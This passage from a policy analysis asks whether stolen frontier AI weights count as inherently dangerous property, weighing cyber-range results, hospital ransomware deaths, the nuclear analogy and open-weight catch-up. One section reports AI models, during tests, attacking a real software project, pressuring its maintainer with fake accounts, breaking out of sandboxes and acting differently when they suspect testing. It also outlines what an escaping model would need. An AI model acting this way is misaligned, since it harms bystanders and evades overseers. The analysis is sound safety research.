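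A state could exploit stolen weights most easily because it can afford the computers, specialists and laboratories, but those resources also mean it needs the model's help less. The analysis that ScholarPeer summarizes concludes that a state program mostly has to be deterred because it can't be blocked, and that stealing a model does not by itself weaken that deterrence. If a state already has a biological weapons program, the danger from that program existed before the theft and is not part of the marginal risk.

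## Could stolen weights cause deaths through cyberattacks or by acting on their own?

A thief who wanted to use a stolen model for cyberattacks would need computers and a network connection, but no laboratory, cultures or manual skill. A cyberattack could therefore follow the theft much sooner than a biological attack could. It would also be much less likely to kill anyone, because the victims of most cyberattacks lose data or money. A stolen model might also cause harm without being told to, but that fits the legal definition of inherently dangerous property less well than an attack that a thief directs.

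### What current models can do to a network

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. The Next Web (2026) reported that in early evaluations the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, including a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. Finding a flaw is only part of an attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures more of the process with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to take over. The results below come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

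| Range | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (weakly defended company network) | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial control system) | Mythos Preview, first version tested | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
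| Zero Energy (hardened company network) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |

AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. Cooling Tower is the most relevant of the three to physical harm because it simulates a seven-step attack on industrial controls (Help Net Security, *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*). The first version of Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

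Zero Energy is the hardest range, and AISI did not plant a way in. The models received an objective and no human help. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

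AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, as a thief could, which makes the result more relevant to theft. Other conditions made the test easier than a real attack. Nobody monitored the network or responded to alarms, one standard Windows protection was off, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But the test was harder in that the network had no careless users or forgotten old systems, which give real attackers an opening. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which is closer to what a commander would want to know about a thief.

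These abilities are also changing quickly. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on improved faster than that trend. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in June 2026, never solved Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra, which was publicly available by September, solved it every time. Someone who stole the newest weights could therefore have, for a while, an ability that older models lacked. A commander would need to know which version of a model had been stolen, because versions with the same name can differ in ability. Epoch AI, a research group, found that an early internal version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, while the version that outside partners received in April was much stronger.

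### Senator Warner's account

The most dramatic public claim about a model's hacking ability came from Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee. On June 11, 2026, at the Senate Banking Committee hearing *AI and the American Dream* (2026), he said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. Warner was relaying what he had been told about a classified test, and he attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command. Rudd did not testify at the hearing, and its four witnesses came from an industry group and three policy organizations.

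An unnamed US official later gave the Associated Press a more modest account, confirming that Mythos had identified vulnerabilities within hours but adding that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time (KIRO 7, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. Shashank Joshi, who had quoted Warner in *The Economist*, wrote that it would be a mistake to take the remark literally, because the result surely depended on other tools and very particular conditions. The NSA reportedly ran the test itself to look for weaknesses in its own networks, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened*.

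Two outside experts raised further doubts in IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026). Adrian Sanabria argued that Mythos needed an expert to direct it before it found anything significant. That was a fair reading of the evidence in June, but the Zero Energy result has since weakened his argument, at least for newer models. Jake Williams pointed out that an attacker must get onto a classified network before exploiting anything there. His objection still holds, because the NSA's testers presumably had access that a thief would lack.

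Even if Warner's account were entirely true, it would not show that anyone's life was in danger. Someone who can read classified files can do enormous damage to national security, which might support a presidential designation of the weights as a vital asset if lives were also at risk. To designate them as inherently dangerous property, a commander would have to say which systems an attacker could reach and how attacking those systems would hurt people.

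### The rise in attacks since September

On November 24, 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Three weeks earlier, officials had warned of an unprecedented rise in cyberattacks in the coming months, but experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more flaws to match the number that companies were finding and fixing (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

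The attackers mostly did not need a stolen frontier model. The NCSC attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to widely available hacking software, which criminals combined with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones. It found that the attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness, and judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. This is fairly strong evidence that stolen weights would add little to ordinary cybercrime, where the victims have poor security. It is much weaker evidence about well-defended targets, where Zero Energy suggests the newest models have an advantage. The signatories of the June letter against the export controls were also skeptical of that advantage, writing that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

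One of the hacking tools in the NCSC's report was reportedly used to breach the European Commission in October. A breach like that can be costly and politically serious without injuring anyone, as can a stolen customer database, a ransom payment or a week of lost production. None of these losses counts toward the legal definition, however large.

### How often do cyberattacks kill?

The best evidence comes from hospitals, where ransomware (software that locks an organization's systems until it pays) can delay urgent care. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) linked a database of attacks on US hospitals to claims from Medicare, the public insurance program that mainly covers people over 65. Its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), reports that deaths in the hospital rose by 34 to 38 percent among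 patients already there when an attack began. The number of patients treated fell by 17 to 24 percent in the first week and recovered within three weeks.

About three in every 100 hospitalized Medicare patients ordinarily die, according to SecureWorld (2024), which was apparently describing earlier work by the same team. An increase of 34 to 38 percent brings that to about four in 100, or roughly one extra death for every 100 patients. If an attack hit a hospital with 200 Medicare patients, two more of them would die on average. If the deaths are independent, the chance of at least one extra death is about 87 percent (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). An attack on a large hospital therefore threatens death in the sense the directive requires.

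Such deaths have been uncommon nationally, however. SecureWorld reports an estimate that ransomware killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients between 2016 and 2021, or about 7 to 11 a year. The full total must be higher, since it would include younger patients.

It is hard to prove that a cyberattack caused a particular death. A feature by Zacharakos describes a lawsuit that blamed a newborn's death at Springhill Medical Center in Alabama on disruption from a 2019 attack. Attacks can also harm patients at other hospitals, and the harm can come weeks later. During a month-long attack on four hospitals in 2021, two nearby emergency departments had more patients, longer waits and more stroke cases, according to the American Hospital Association (2023). Becker's Hospital Review reports early findings from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that regions whose intensive care beds filled past a certain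 point were more likely to see excess deaths two to six weeks afterward.

The nearest precedent for a stolen file endangering patients is WannaCry. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a hacking tool that experts widely attribute to the NSA. Four weeks later, attackers used it in the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, according to Britain's National Audit Office. Researchers studying hospital records found no rise in deaths. Anyone who had classified the tool as inherently dangerous property before it leaked could have cited the short delay and the number of hospitals affected as support, but probably not any deaths.

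Cyberattacks on power and water systems have had milder effects so far. In December 2015, hackers cut electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. In November 2023, hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, but the drinking water stayed safe. No death from either attack is well documented, and staff in both cases could switch to manual operation.

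Attempts on such targets are frequent. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its supporting ecosystem in the year to May 2026, and believed about three quarters were linked to states. The count isn't limited to incidents that interrupted a service or hurt someone. In November, the agency's head forecast AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years, according to the headline of NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026).

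A frontier model might enable more harmful cyberattacks than past ones. A hospital under attack can send ambulances to its neighbors, and a utility can send engineers to operate equipment by hand, but both responses work only if the attack is limited. If one group could run hundreds of copies of a model at a few hundred dollars per target, it might hit every hospital in a region at once, and patients would have nowhere to go. This is the best argument for treating cyber-capable weights as a threat to life, but it is a forecast, since no attack of this kind has happened.

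The imminence element is easier to meet for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. A run of under a day on rented computers is close to "ready to happen", whereas a biologist with stolen weights still has weeks of work ahead. It is harder to connect the theft to a death, because a thief might spy, steal money, sell the file or attack a factory, and only some of those uses endanger anyone's life. Stolen weights would very probably lead to more cyberattacks, and more attacks on hospitals would very probably lead to more deaths, but a commander could not say that a particular theft would create an imminent threat of either. That would change if the thief belonged to a group already preparing to attack hospitals or a power grid, but, as with biology, a commander who classifies the weights in advance would not know this.

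### What a model could do without a person directing it

Researchers often describe a model's independence by its time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, 2025) defines as how long people typically take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, public models would reach a working month, or about 160 hours, in roughly nine months.

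A model with a time horizon of 27 hours fails half its attempts at tasks of that length, and the tasks are mostly software problems with checkable answers. The figure therefore does not mean that the model can sustain itself for 27 hours. A model that had to complete four such tasks in a row without retrying would succeed about one time in 16 (0.5⁴). In practice it could often retry, unless a failure alerted someone who could shut it down.

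To cause harm over a long period with nobody's help, a model would need at least the following:

- **Computers.** A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Loading it would nearly fill the memory of eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, which hold 141 gigabytes each. Someone's laptop would not be enough, so the model would have to rent or break into data center equipment.
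- **Money.** It could earn or steal enough to pay for the equipment, but payments leave records and companies can close accounts.
- **Access.** It would need a way out of its developer's network and into whatever it was going to damage, along with a way to avoid being noticed.

A thief would solve much of this problem for the model. Someone who steals weights to use them will supply computers and pay the bills, and may connect the model to the internet without the monitoring its developer used. A stolen model is therefore more likely to act independently than one that has to escape by itself.

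Models have already done things in tests that their testers did not intend. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in summer 2026, mostly by basic means. In the most detailed case, at AISI in July, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. AISI reported in October, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, that no harm resulted. During the test, the model had internet access and its cyber safeguards were off, which is roughly how a thief would run it.

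One explanation is that the model thought it was in a simulation. When AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person who had nothing to do with the test, the rate of attacks did not fall. A letter from Rep. Casar's office to Anthropic describes similar behavior in the company's own evaluations. According to the letter, Mythos 5 recognized that its action would be a real attack if its environment were real, and then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". The earliest of those incidents happened in April 2026, and Anthropic did not notice it for about three months. This explanation is not very reassuring, because a model that can convince itself that a real target is fake could make the same mistake with a hospital.

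Newer models appear to behave better. Anthropic tests how often its models use credentials or files from outside a sandbox, an isolated test environment. With the sandbox deliberately weakened, Mythos 5 did so in 39 percent of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent, as Help Net Security reported in November in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Suspicion that it was being tested also appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behavior outside tests harder to predict. A thief can also retrain the weights, so a stolen model may not behave as well as it did in Anthropic's tests.

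These results are good evidence that a model can attack a real target without being asked to, but much weaker evidence of a threat to life. The targets were computer systems and software projects. The accounts describe models accessing other people's systems, which is considerably less than copying out their own weights and keeping themselves running.

### Property that acts

The directive's definition concerns property "in the hands of" an unauthorized individual. That wording suits a rifle, which does nothing on its own. It also fits a model well enough when a thief directs it to attack a hospital, because the thief is then using the weights as a weapon.

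The definition fits less well if the thief uses the model for an ordinary crime, such as stealing money, and the model shuts down a hospital's systems in the process. The thief did not intend to hurt anyone, but the definition does not mention intent, and the directive lists a kind of property that can spread harm by itself. If somebody stole a vial of plague bacteria to sell and dropped it on a train, the bacteria would infect passengers whatever the thief had planned. A commander could reasonably argue that unauthorized possession creates the danger in both cases, because the thief has removed the item from the people and equipment that kept it contained.

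The analogy is limited because laboratory containment for plague is well understood and works nearly all the time, so the vial is far more dangerous outside the laboratory. The incidents with AI models happened while authorized people were running the models, at the companies that built them or at a government institute. If a model is about as likely to attack someone from its owner's data center as from a thief's, the theft has created little new danger, and the same question about marginal risk arises as with open-weight models. How much danger a theft adds would depend on how well the owner was containing the model beforehand. Anthropic missed its own incident for three months, which suggests that a theft sometimes adds less danger than the owner may believe.

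A model that copied itself out of a data center would fit the definition worst of all. It is hard to call this theft when no person took anything. The copy might also be running on the servers of a company that did not know it was there. That company's staff would arguably be unauthorized individuals in possession of dangerous property, an absurd result, since they would be victims.

Classifying the weights as inherently dangerous property would not help a guard stop someone from sending them out over a network. At one gigabit per second, a terabyte file takes about two hours and fifteen minutes to transfer, and an armed guard at the door would see nothing, whether the sender was a hacker abroad or the model itself. Someone could stop the transfer by cutting the connection or the power, neither of which requires permission to use deadly force.

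Guards would have a person to stop only if someone inside helped, for instance by carrying a drive out or connecting a device to the network. The model might have persuaded that person to help. As with any other theft, the classification would matter only if lesser force failed.

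## Should dangerous weights be treated like nuclear material?

Neither the biological nor the cyber evidence shows that a particular theft of weights would put lives in immediate danger, but one argument for strict protection doesn't depend on such evidence. Governments guard plutonium because of what somebody might do with it, even when they know of no specific plot, and some people think the weights of the most capable AI models deserve the same caution.

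The comparison is common. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It describes proposals for an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites, and for controls on advanced chips modeled on controls on bomb material.

Treating weights "like nuclear material" could mean requiring owners to meet security standards, requiring a license to possess them, punishing theft more severely, or letting guards use deadly force. An argument for one of these measures does not necessarily support the others.

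### The argument

Different authors supply different parts of the argument, which runs as follows:

1. Someone who misused an advanced model could kill a very large number of people.
2. Nobody can undo a theft of the weights.
3. Making such a model is hard and using it is easy, so the finished file is the place to put the guard.
4. A private owner would bear only part of the loss from a theft, and so will spend too little on preventing one.
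5. Congress has already accepted this reasoning for nuclear material.
6. The government should therefore treat dangerous weights as it treats nuclear material.

Some people who reject the conclusion still accept the first premise. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner agrees that advanced AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen, and that a single attack could kill thousands or millions of people. Toner was responding to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep such models away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking chips, securing weights and building safeguards into models.

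The second premise is even stronger for weights than for plutonium. AISI has called open-weight models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI was describing published models, which anyone can obtain, whereas a spy agency that stole a model would probably keep it to itself. But the owner could not undo the theft either. Police who recover stolen plutonium can weigh it to check that they have all of it, but recovering a stolen drive doesn't show whether other copies exist.

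Aschenbrenner (2024) supports the third premise in *Situational Awareness*, pointing out that a finished AI model is just a large file on a computer. Trillions of dollars of investment would count for little if China could steal that file. But Aschenbrenner worried mainly that the United States would lose its lead, not that a thief would use the model to kill people.

Aschenbrenner also complained that AI companies guarded their secrets like "random SaaS software", or ordinary software sold by subscription. Some companies have improved their security since then, but they still have an economic reason to do too little. Suppose a theft would cost a developer $1 billion and everyone else $10 billion, and that a $150 million security system would cut the chance of theft by ten percentage points. On average, the system would save the developer $100 million, which is less than its price, even though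 it would save the developer and everyone else a combined $1.1 billion.

Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic argue in *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (The National Interest, 2025) that AI regulation should follow the precedent of nuclear technology, which Congress opened to private business in 1954 under a single federal regulator. They want similarly clear, centralized rules for AI, largely because they think such rules would help American companies lead. The 1954 law served to permit private use as much as to guard dangerous material.

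Congress accepted this reasoning for a material with particular physical properties, so the conclusion follows for weights only if they resemble that material in relevant ways.

### Stopping one thief may not keep the secret

Plutonium is scarce and can't be copied. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that countries that control bomb material can keep it from others, but AI has no such "excludable" ingredient. People can copy technical knowledge indefinitely, and companies have commercial reasons to make their models widely available. The nearest equivalent to plutonium is advanced chips, but Horowitz and Kahn point to reports of large-scale chip smuggling into China.

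Guarding weights is less effective than guarding plutonium because weights can be copied. A guard who stops a thief with two kilograms of plutonium keeps that plutonium out of the wrong hands. Stopping a thief with a drive full of weights keeps them secret only if the thief has not already sent a copy elsewhere and nobody stole them earlier. A real guard would not know the odds, but suppose there is a 30 percent chance that this thief has sent a copy and, independently, a 20 percent chance that another group already has one. The chance that stopping the thief keeps the weights secret is then 0.7 × 0.8, or 56 percent.

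The owner of stolen weights also loses nothing physical and could keep serving customers. That may matter in a theft trial, but it has little to do with danger, the subject of the rule on inherently dangerous property.

The best reply to the copying objection is that copying makes the first theft more serious, even though it makes later thefts less so. A stolen kilogram of plutonium can go into only one bomb, but one stolen file can equip any number of attackers.

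Like plutonium, weights are also harder to smuggle out than ideas. A scientist can memorize an idea but not a terabyte of numbers. Hatz describes work by Toby Ord, who studied how Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security and concluded that key AI ideas would leak even from laboratories guarded as closely as Los Alamos.

This reply is convincing if guards notice the theft while every copy of the weights is still inside the building. It gives owners a good reason to spend heavily on preventing a first theft, but it is a much weaker justification for using force against a thief when someone else may already have stolen a copy.

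### Peaceful uses

Horowitz and Kahn also object that AI is a general-purpose technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and weapons are the most important geopolitical use of nuclear technology. They expect AI to be used mostly for commercial purposes or for military purposes other than weapons, such as decision support. AI might help a country acquire weapons of mass destruction, but so might more physics PhDs, and "we don't regulate advanced degrees like we do weapons".

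The comparison with doctorates works better for ordinary use than for theft. Unlike stolen weights, physicists can't be copied, and they can refuse to work on a weapon or report the people who ask them to.

Other dangerous materials have peaceful uses too. Laboratories grow dangerous bacteria to test vaccines, and most nuclear power stations run on enriched uranium. But the nuclear industry can separate the peaceful grade from the dangerous one. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to about 5 percent or less, far below the 20 percent at which it can require the strictest protection. AI developers can't separate model weights this way, because the same file can help a student with chemistry homework or help someone plan a poisoning, and a thief can remove most of the safeguards against harmful use.

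A stronger reply is that people can use a closed model without having its weights, just as a power company's customers can use electricity without having the nuclear fuel. A developer such as OpenAI can send answers to millions of users while keeping the weights under heavy guard. Peaceful use is therefore a serious objection to restricting who may use a model, but not to protecting its weights from theft.

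Some people do need the weights themselves. AISI notes that users can host open-weight models privately, adapt them to particular tasks and pay only for the computing. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. A model that fits on a phone is very unlikely to reach a developer's threshold for catastrophic harm, so a rule about dangerous weights could leave these projects alone.

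The most capable open-weight models are a harder case, because it would be strange for the law to let a guard shoot someone for taking a file that the owner could legally publish the next day. The owner of plutonium can't freely give it away, because anyone who receives it needs permission to hold it. If lawmakers copied the nuclear system consistently, they would have to restrict the release of dangerous weights as well as their theft. Mozilla reports that US policymakers debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

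### How quickly do open-weight models catch up?

Plutonium-239, the kind used in bombs, has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so stolen plutonium stays dangerous for longer than any government can plan, but stolen weights may be much more capable than freely available models for only a few months.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Barry wrote for the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, compared how well AI models can hack. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

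*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found a smaller gap in overall ability, using an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and Fable 5.2 now led with 368.

| Source | What it compares | How far behind open-weight models are |
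|---|---|---|
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall ability | About 3 months for the best model, and about 6 for the best American one |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Overall ability | 4 months on average since January |

The answer also depends on the date. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and it fell a day further behind every day after that. The gap will shrink again when someone releases a better open-weight model.

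A more recent test is consistent with a gap of several months in hacking ability. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, five months before Kimi's weights became public.

These figures suggest a rough limit on how long a theft adds danger:

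months of added danger ≈ gap in months − age of the model in months when stolen

If the gap is six and a half months and a thief takes a model three months after its release, the theft adds danger for about three and a half months. That is plenty of time for a cyberattack. A biological attack might take longer to prepare, in which case the attackers could finish with a free model. A thief who stole an unreleased model would have more time, and Raschka cautions that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

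Open-weight models may also refuse dangerous requests no more often than stolen ones. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, offensive hacking and sensitive biology tasks. The model refused none of them and was only a few months behind leading closed models on such work.

Supporters of the nuclear comparison can reply that an absolute danger does not lessen because others share it. The directive gives them some support. Its list of inherently dangerous property includes arms and ammunition, even though many Americans could buy a rifle in a store, so the Department of Defense evidently did not limit the list to things a thief could get only by stealing them.

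But a gun store charges money, checks its customers' backgrounds, and does not sell portable missiles, whereas anyone can download an open-weight model for free. Shooting a thief who steals weights that are no better than a free model protects nobody. The remaining danger is a reason to prepare for attacks by anyone who can download such a model, rather than to guard one particular copy.

The gap may matter most for defense. Toner calls it an "adaptation buffer", a period when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. They might repair software, screen orders for synthetic DNA or stockpile protective equipment. If defenders expected six months of warning but a thief published the weights after one month, the defenders would lose five months of preparation. This is a good reason to guard weights even if the advantage they give is temporary.

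It is uncertain how much those months matter. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, revisited an earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April. The claim rested on GLM-5.3, which Lambert considered about as capable as Mythos and which had been freely available for over a month with little visible effect. A wave of serious software flaws that people called "Black October" then followed. On October 30, Lambert still largely stood by the claim but was "nervous about it", and accepted that "fine" might be too mild a word for an expensive and turbulent period for the software industry.

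The episode is evidence against the idea that one leaked model would immediately cause mass death, but it is weaker evidence about the next model. The disruption so far had mostly affected companies that run large digital products, and Lambert was unsure whether public infrastructure would stay unaffected.

### What a thief would still need

The third premise is that using a model is easy. Getting answers from stolen weights is fairly easy for someone with enough computers, but a biological attacker would still need to obtain materials and equipment and do skilled laboratory work. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that governments can make those steps harder without tight controls on AI.

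Hacking also takes several steps, as Lambert points out. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. An attacker would still have to put such a site online and get the right people to visit it.

Someone who steals enriched uranium also has work left to do, so these steps do not by themselves invalidate the comparison. The more important difference is that an attacker can more easily do without the weights. Every nuclear bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium (or, in principle, uranium-233), so guarding those materials blocks every route to a bomb. Weights are only one source of expertise, and an attacker without them might recruit a specialist or use another model. The exception is a group that lacks only expertise.

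Horowitz and Kahn add that nuclear weapons have a binary value, because a country either has one or does not, and even an old, crude bomb changes how other countries treat it. The value of an AI model, by contrast, rises gradually with its performance. They accept that a future superintelligence might give its creator a sudden and lasting advantage, but consider the idea ambiguous and unproven.

It is harder to say where dangerous weights begin than where dangerous nuclear material does. A nuclear explosive needs a minimum amount of material, whereas a slightly worse model just gives slightly worse help. But lawmakers often draw lines on a gradual scale, such as the limits on how much botulinum toxin or ricin a researcher may hold. Gradual danger is therefore a reason for several tiers of protection rather than none.

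### Defenders need the same models

A model that can find a flaw in a hospital's software can also help the hospital fix it, whereas plutonium has no comparable defensive use other than deterring an enemy.

Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI models with fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail. Fuzzers have been better than people at finding some kinds of flaws for years, and anyone can download them. Attackers could use fuzzers too, but defenders had better access to their own systems and benefited more. They acknowledge that defenders fared worse in the early years of the internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

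The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) also argues for building defenses, specifically AI systems that learn what normal activity looks like and respond to departures from it. Its reason is that export controls and ethical pledges cannot keep up with a technology that is "cheap to copy".

But most defenders need access to a model, not a copy of its weights. A hospital can use a developer's model to inspect its software, as any other customer would. Organizations with secret networks may need their own copies, but the law could authorize them individually, as it does with users of plutonium. The need for defense is therefore a strong argument against restrictions on access like those in the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, but a very weak one against stricter rules for storing the weights.

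### Are pathogens or cryptographic keys a better comparison?

Pathogens and cryptographic keys can be copied, as model weights can, so comparing weights to them avoids one of the main problems with the nuclear comparison. A cryptographic key is a secret number that unlocks encrypted data or proves who sent a message.

| | Plutonium | Pathogen culture | Cryptographic key | Frontier weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
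| Can a thief copy it? | No | Yes, by growing more | Yes, instantly | Yes, though the file is large |
| Can the owner make a stolen copy useless? | No | No | Usually, by replacing the key | No |
| What else does a thief need? | The means to build a weapon | The means to grow and spread it | Access to whatever it unlocks | Computers, and whatever the attack requires |
| How does the danger change? | Hardly at all | It can fall with better vaccines and treatments | It largely ends when the owner replaces the key | The added danger falls as free models catch up |
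| Do defenders need it? | Only for deterrence | Yes, for vaccines and tests | The owner needs it for everyday security | Yes, to find and fix flaws |

Pathogens are the closest match overall, because a thief can copy them unnoticed and researchers need them to develop protection.

The rules on pathogens also help answer the objection that a thief could use a free model instead. Anthrax bacteria live in soil in many parts of the world, but American laboratories must still guard their cultures closely, because a pure, identified strain saves an attacker a good deal of work. By the same reasoning, the government could require developers to guard a model that is only somewhat better than the free ones.

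Model weights are an imperfect match for pathogens because a stolen culture already contains what makes people ill, whereas a model supplies advice or hacking ability. A model also has far more uses than anthrax. A pathogen can be listed if it has only the "potential" to pose a severe threat, so the comparison mainly supports laboratory-style rules on who may hold weights and how they must store them.

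Like weights, keys are pure information. The directive's example of "sensitive codes" shows that the Department of Defense already accepts deadly force to protect some information, but only information in the class of vital assets, which the President designates.

A key also opens something specific, so an official can say before any theft whether a code would unlock a weapon or somebody's email account. A general-purpose model has many possible uses, which makes its danger harder to state in advance. The owner of a stolen code can usually replace it, but a developer cannot cancel a stolen copy of a model. The comparison with keys is therefore too weak to show that weights are dangerous.

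Encryption keys are more useful for protecting weights. If a developer encrypts the file properly, a thief who takes the drive without the key gets a terabyte of meaningless data. A typical modern key is only 32 bytes long, so the developer can keep it in specialized hardware far more easily than the whole model. The protection is incomplete because a computer must decrypt the weights to run the model, and someone could steal them then.

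Nuclear weapons have a similar safeguard called permissive action links, which are locks that stop a weapon from arming without the right code. Hatz mentions a proposal for "Permissive Action Links for AI". Encryption also affects whether weights can be inherently dangerous property at all, because a stolen encrypted drive would create no threat unless the thief also had the key or another way to access the weights. A commander would be sensible to consider whether a thief could read a drive before classifying it as inherently dangerous.

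### What the comparison can justify

Most published arguments against the nuclear model address policies broader than guarding weights. Horowitz and Kahn oppose an international non-proliferation system for AI, and Toner opposes trying to keep an AI capability away from terrorists forever. Toner supports limited efforts to delay the spread of dangerous models and says many non-proliferation advocates have fairly similar aims, such as preventing China from stealing American models. Hatz finds that the nuclear comparison can be useful even without a close match, because people can learn from it that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

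The argument for security duties holds up fairly well against these objections. A theft cannot be undone, private owners have too little reason to prevent one, and a model's lead over free alternatives can give defenders time to prepare even if it lasts only months. These reasons apply even without proof that a theft would kill anyone. The main costs fall on a few wealthy developers, not on the people who use their models.

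Kapoor and Narayanan consider an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for that harm, and bypasses normal democratic processes. A law imposing these security duties would meet only the first criterion, because it would regulate the owner's own carelessness and Congress could pass it in the ordinary way. However, Zaidi and Dafoe argue, in work described by Hatz, that secrecy can severely damage an organization's deliberations and the trust that countries need in order to cooperate. Security rules should therefore protect the weights without hiding what developers know about a model's dangers.

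The case for licensing is more mixed. Licensing possession of frontier model weights could work because only a few organizations can build such models. It could also cover models that companies use only internally. An article in Lawfare identifies these as a possible source of some of the most serious future risks and as a gap in rules that focus on public release. The same article warns against an arbitrary process with unknown standards and contested legal authority.

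A license tied to a fixed level of ability would soon become unmanageable. Toner points out that a task that required a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. As a nuclear comparison, Toner imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. An AI license would need a threshold that moves with the frontier, or it would eventually cover many ordinary computer owners.

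Kapoor and Narayanan worry that governments would respond to this pressure by restricting open-weight models, ordinary access and even research. They recall that the US government once limited exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. That history is a good warning against banning publication. It is less relevant to theft, because the programmer wanted to share the software, while a closed model's developer wants to keep its weights private.

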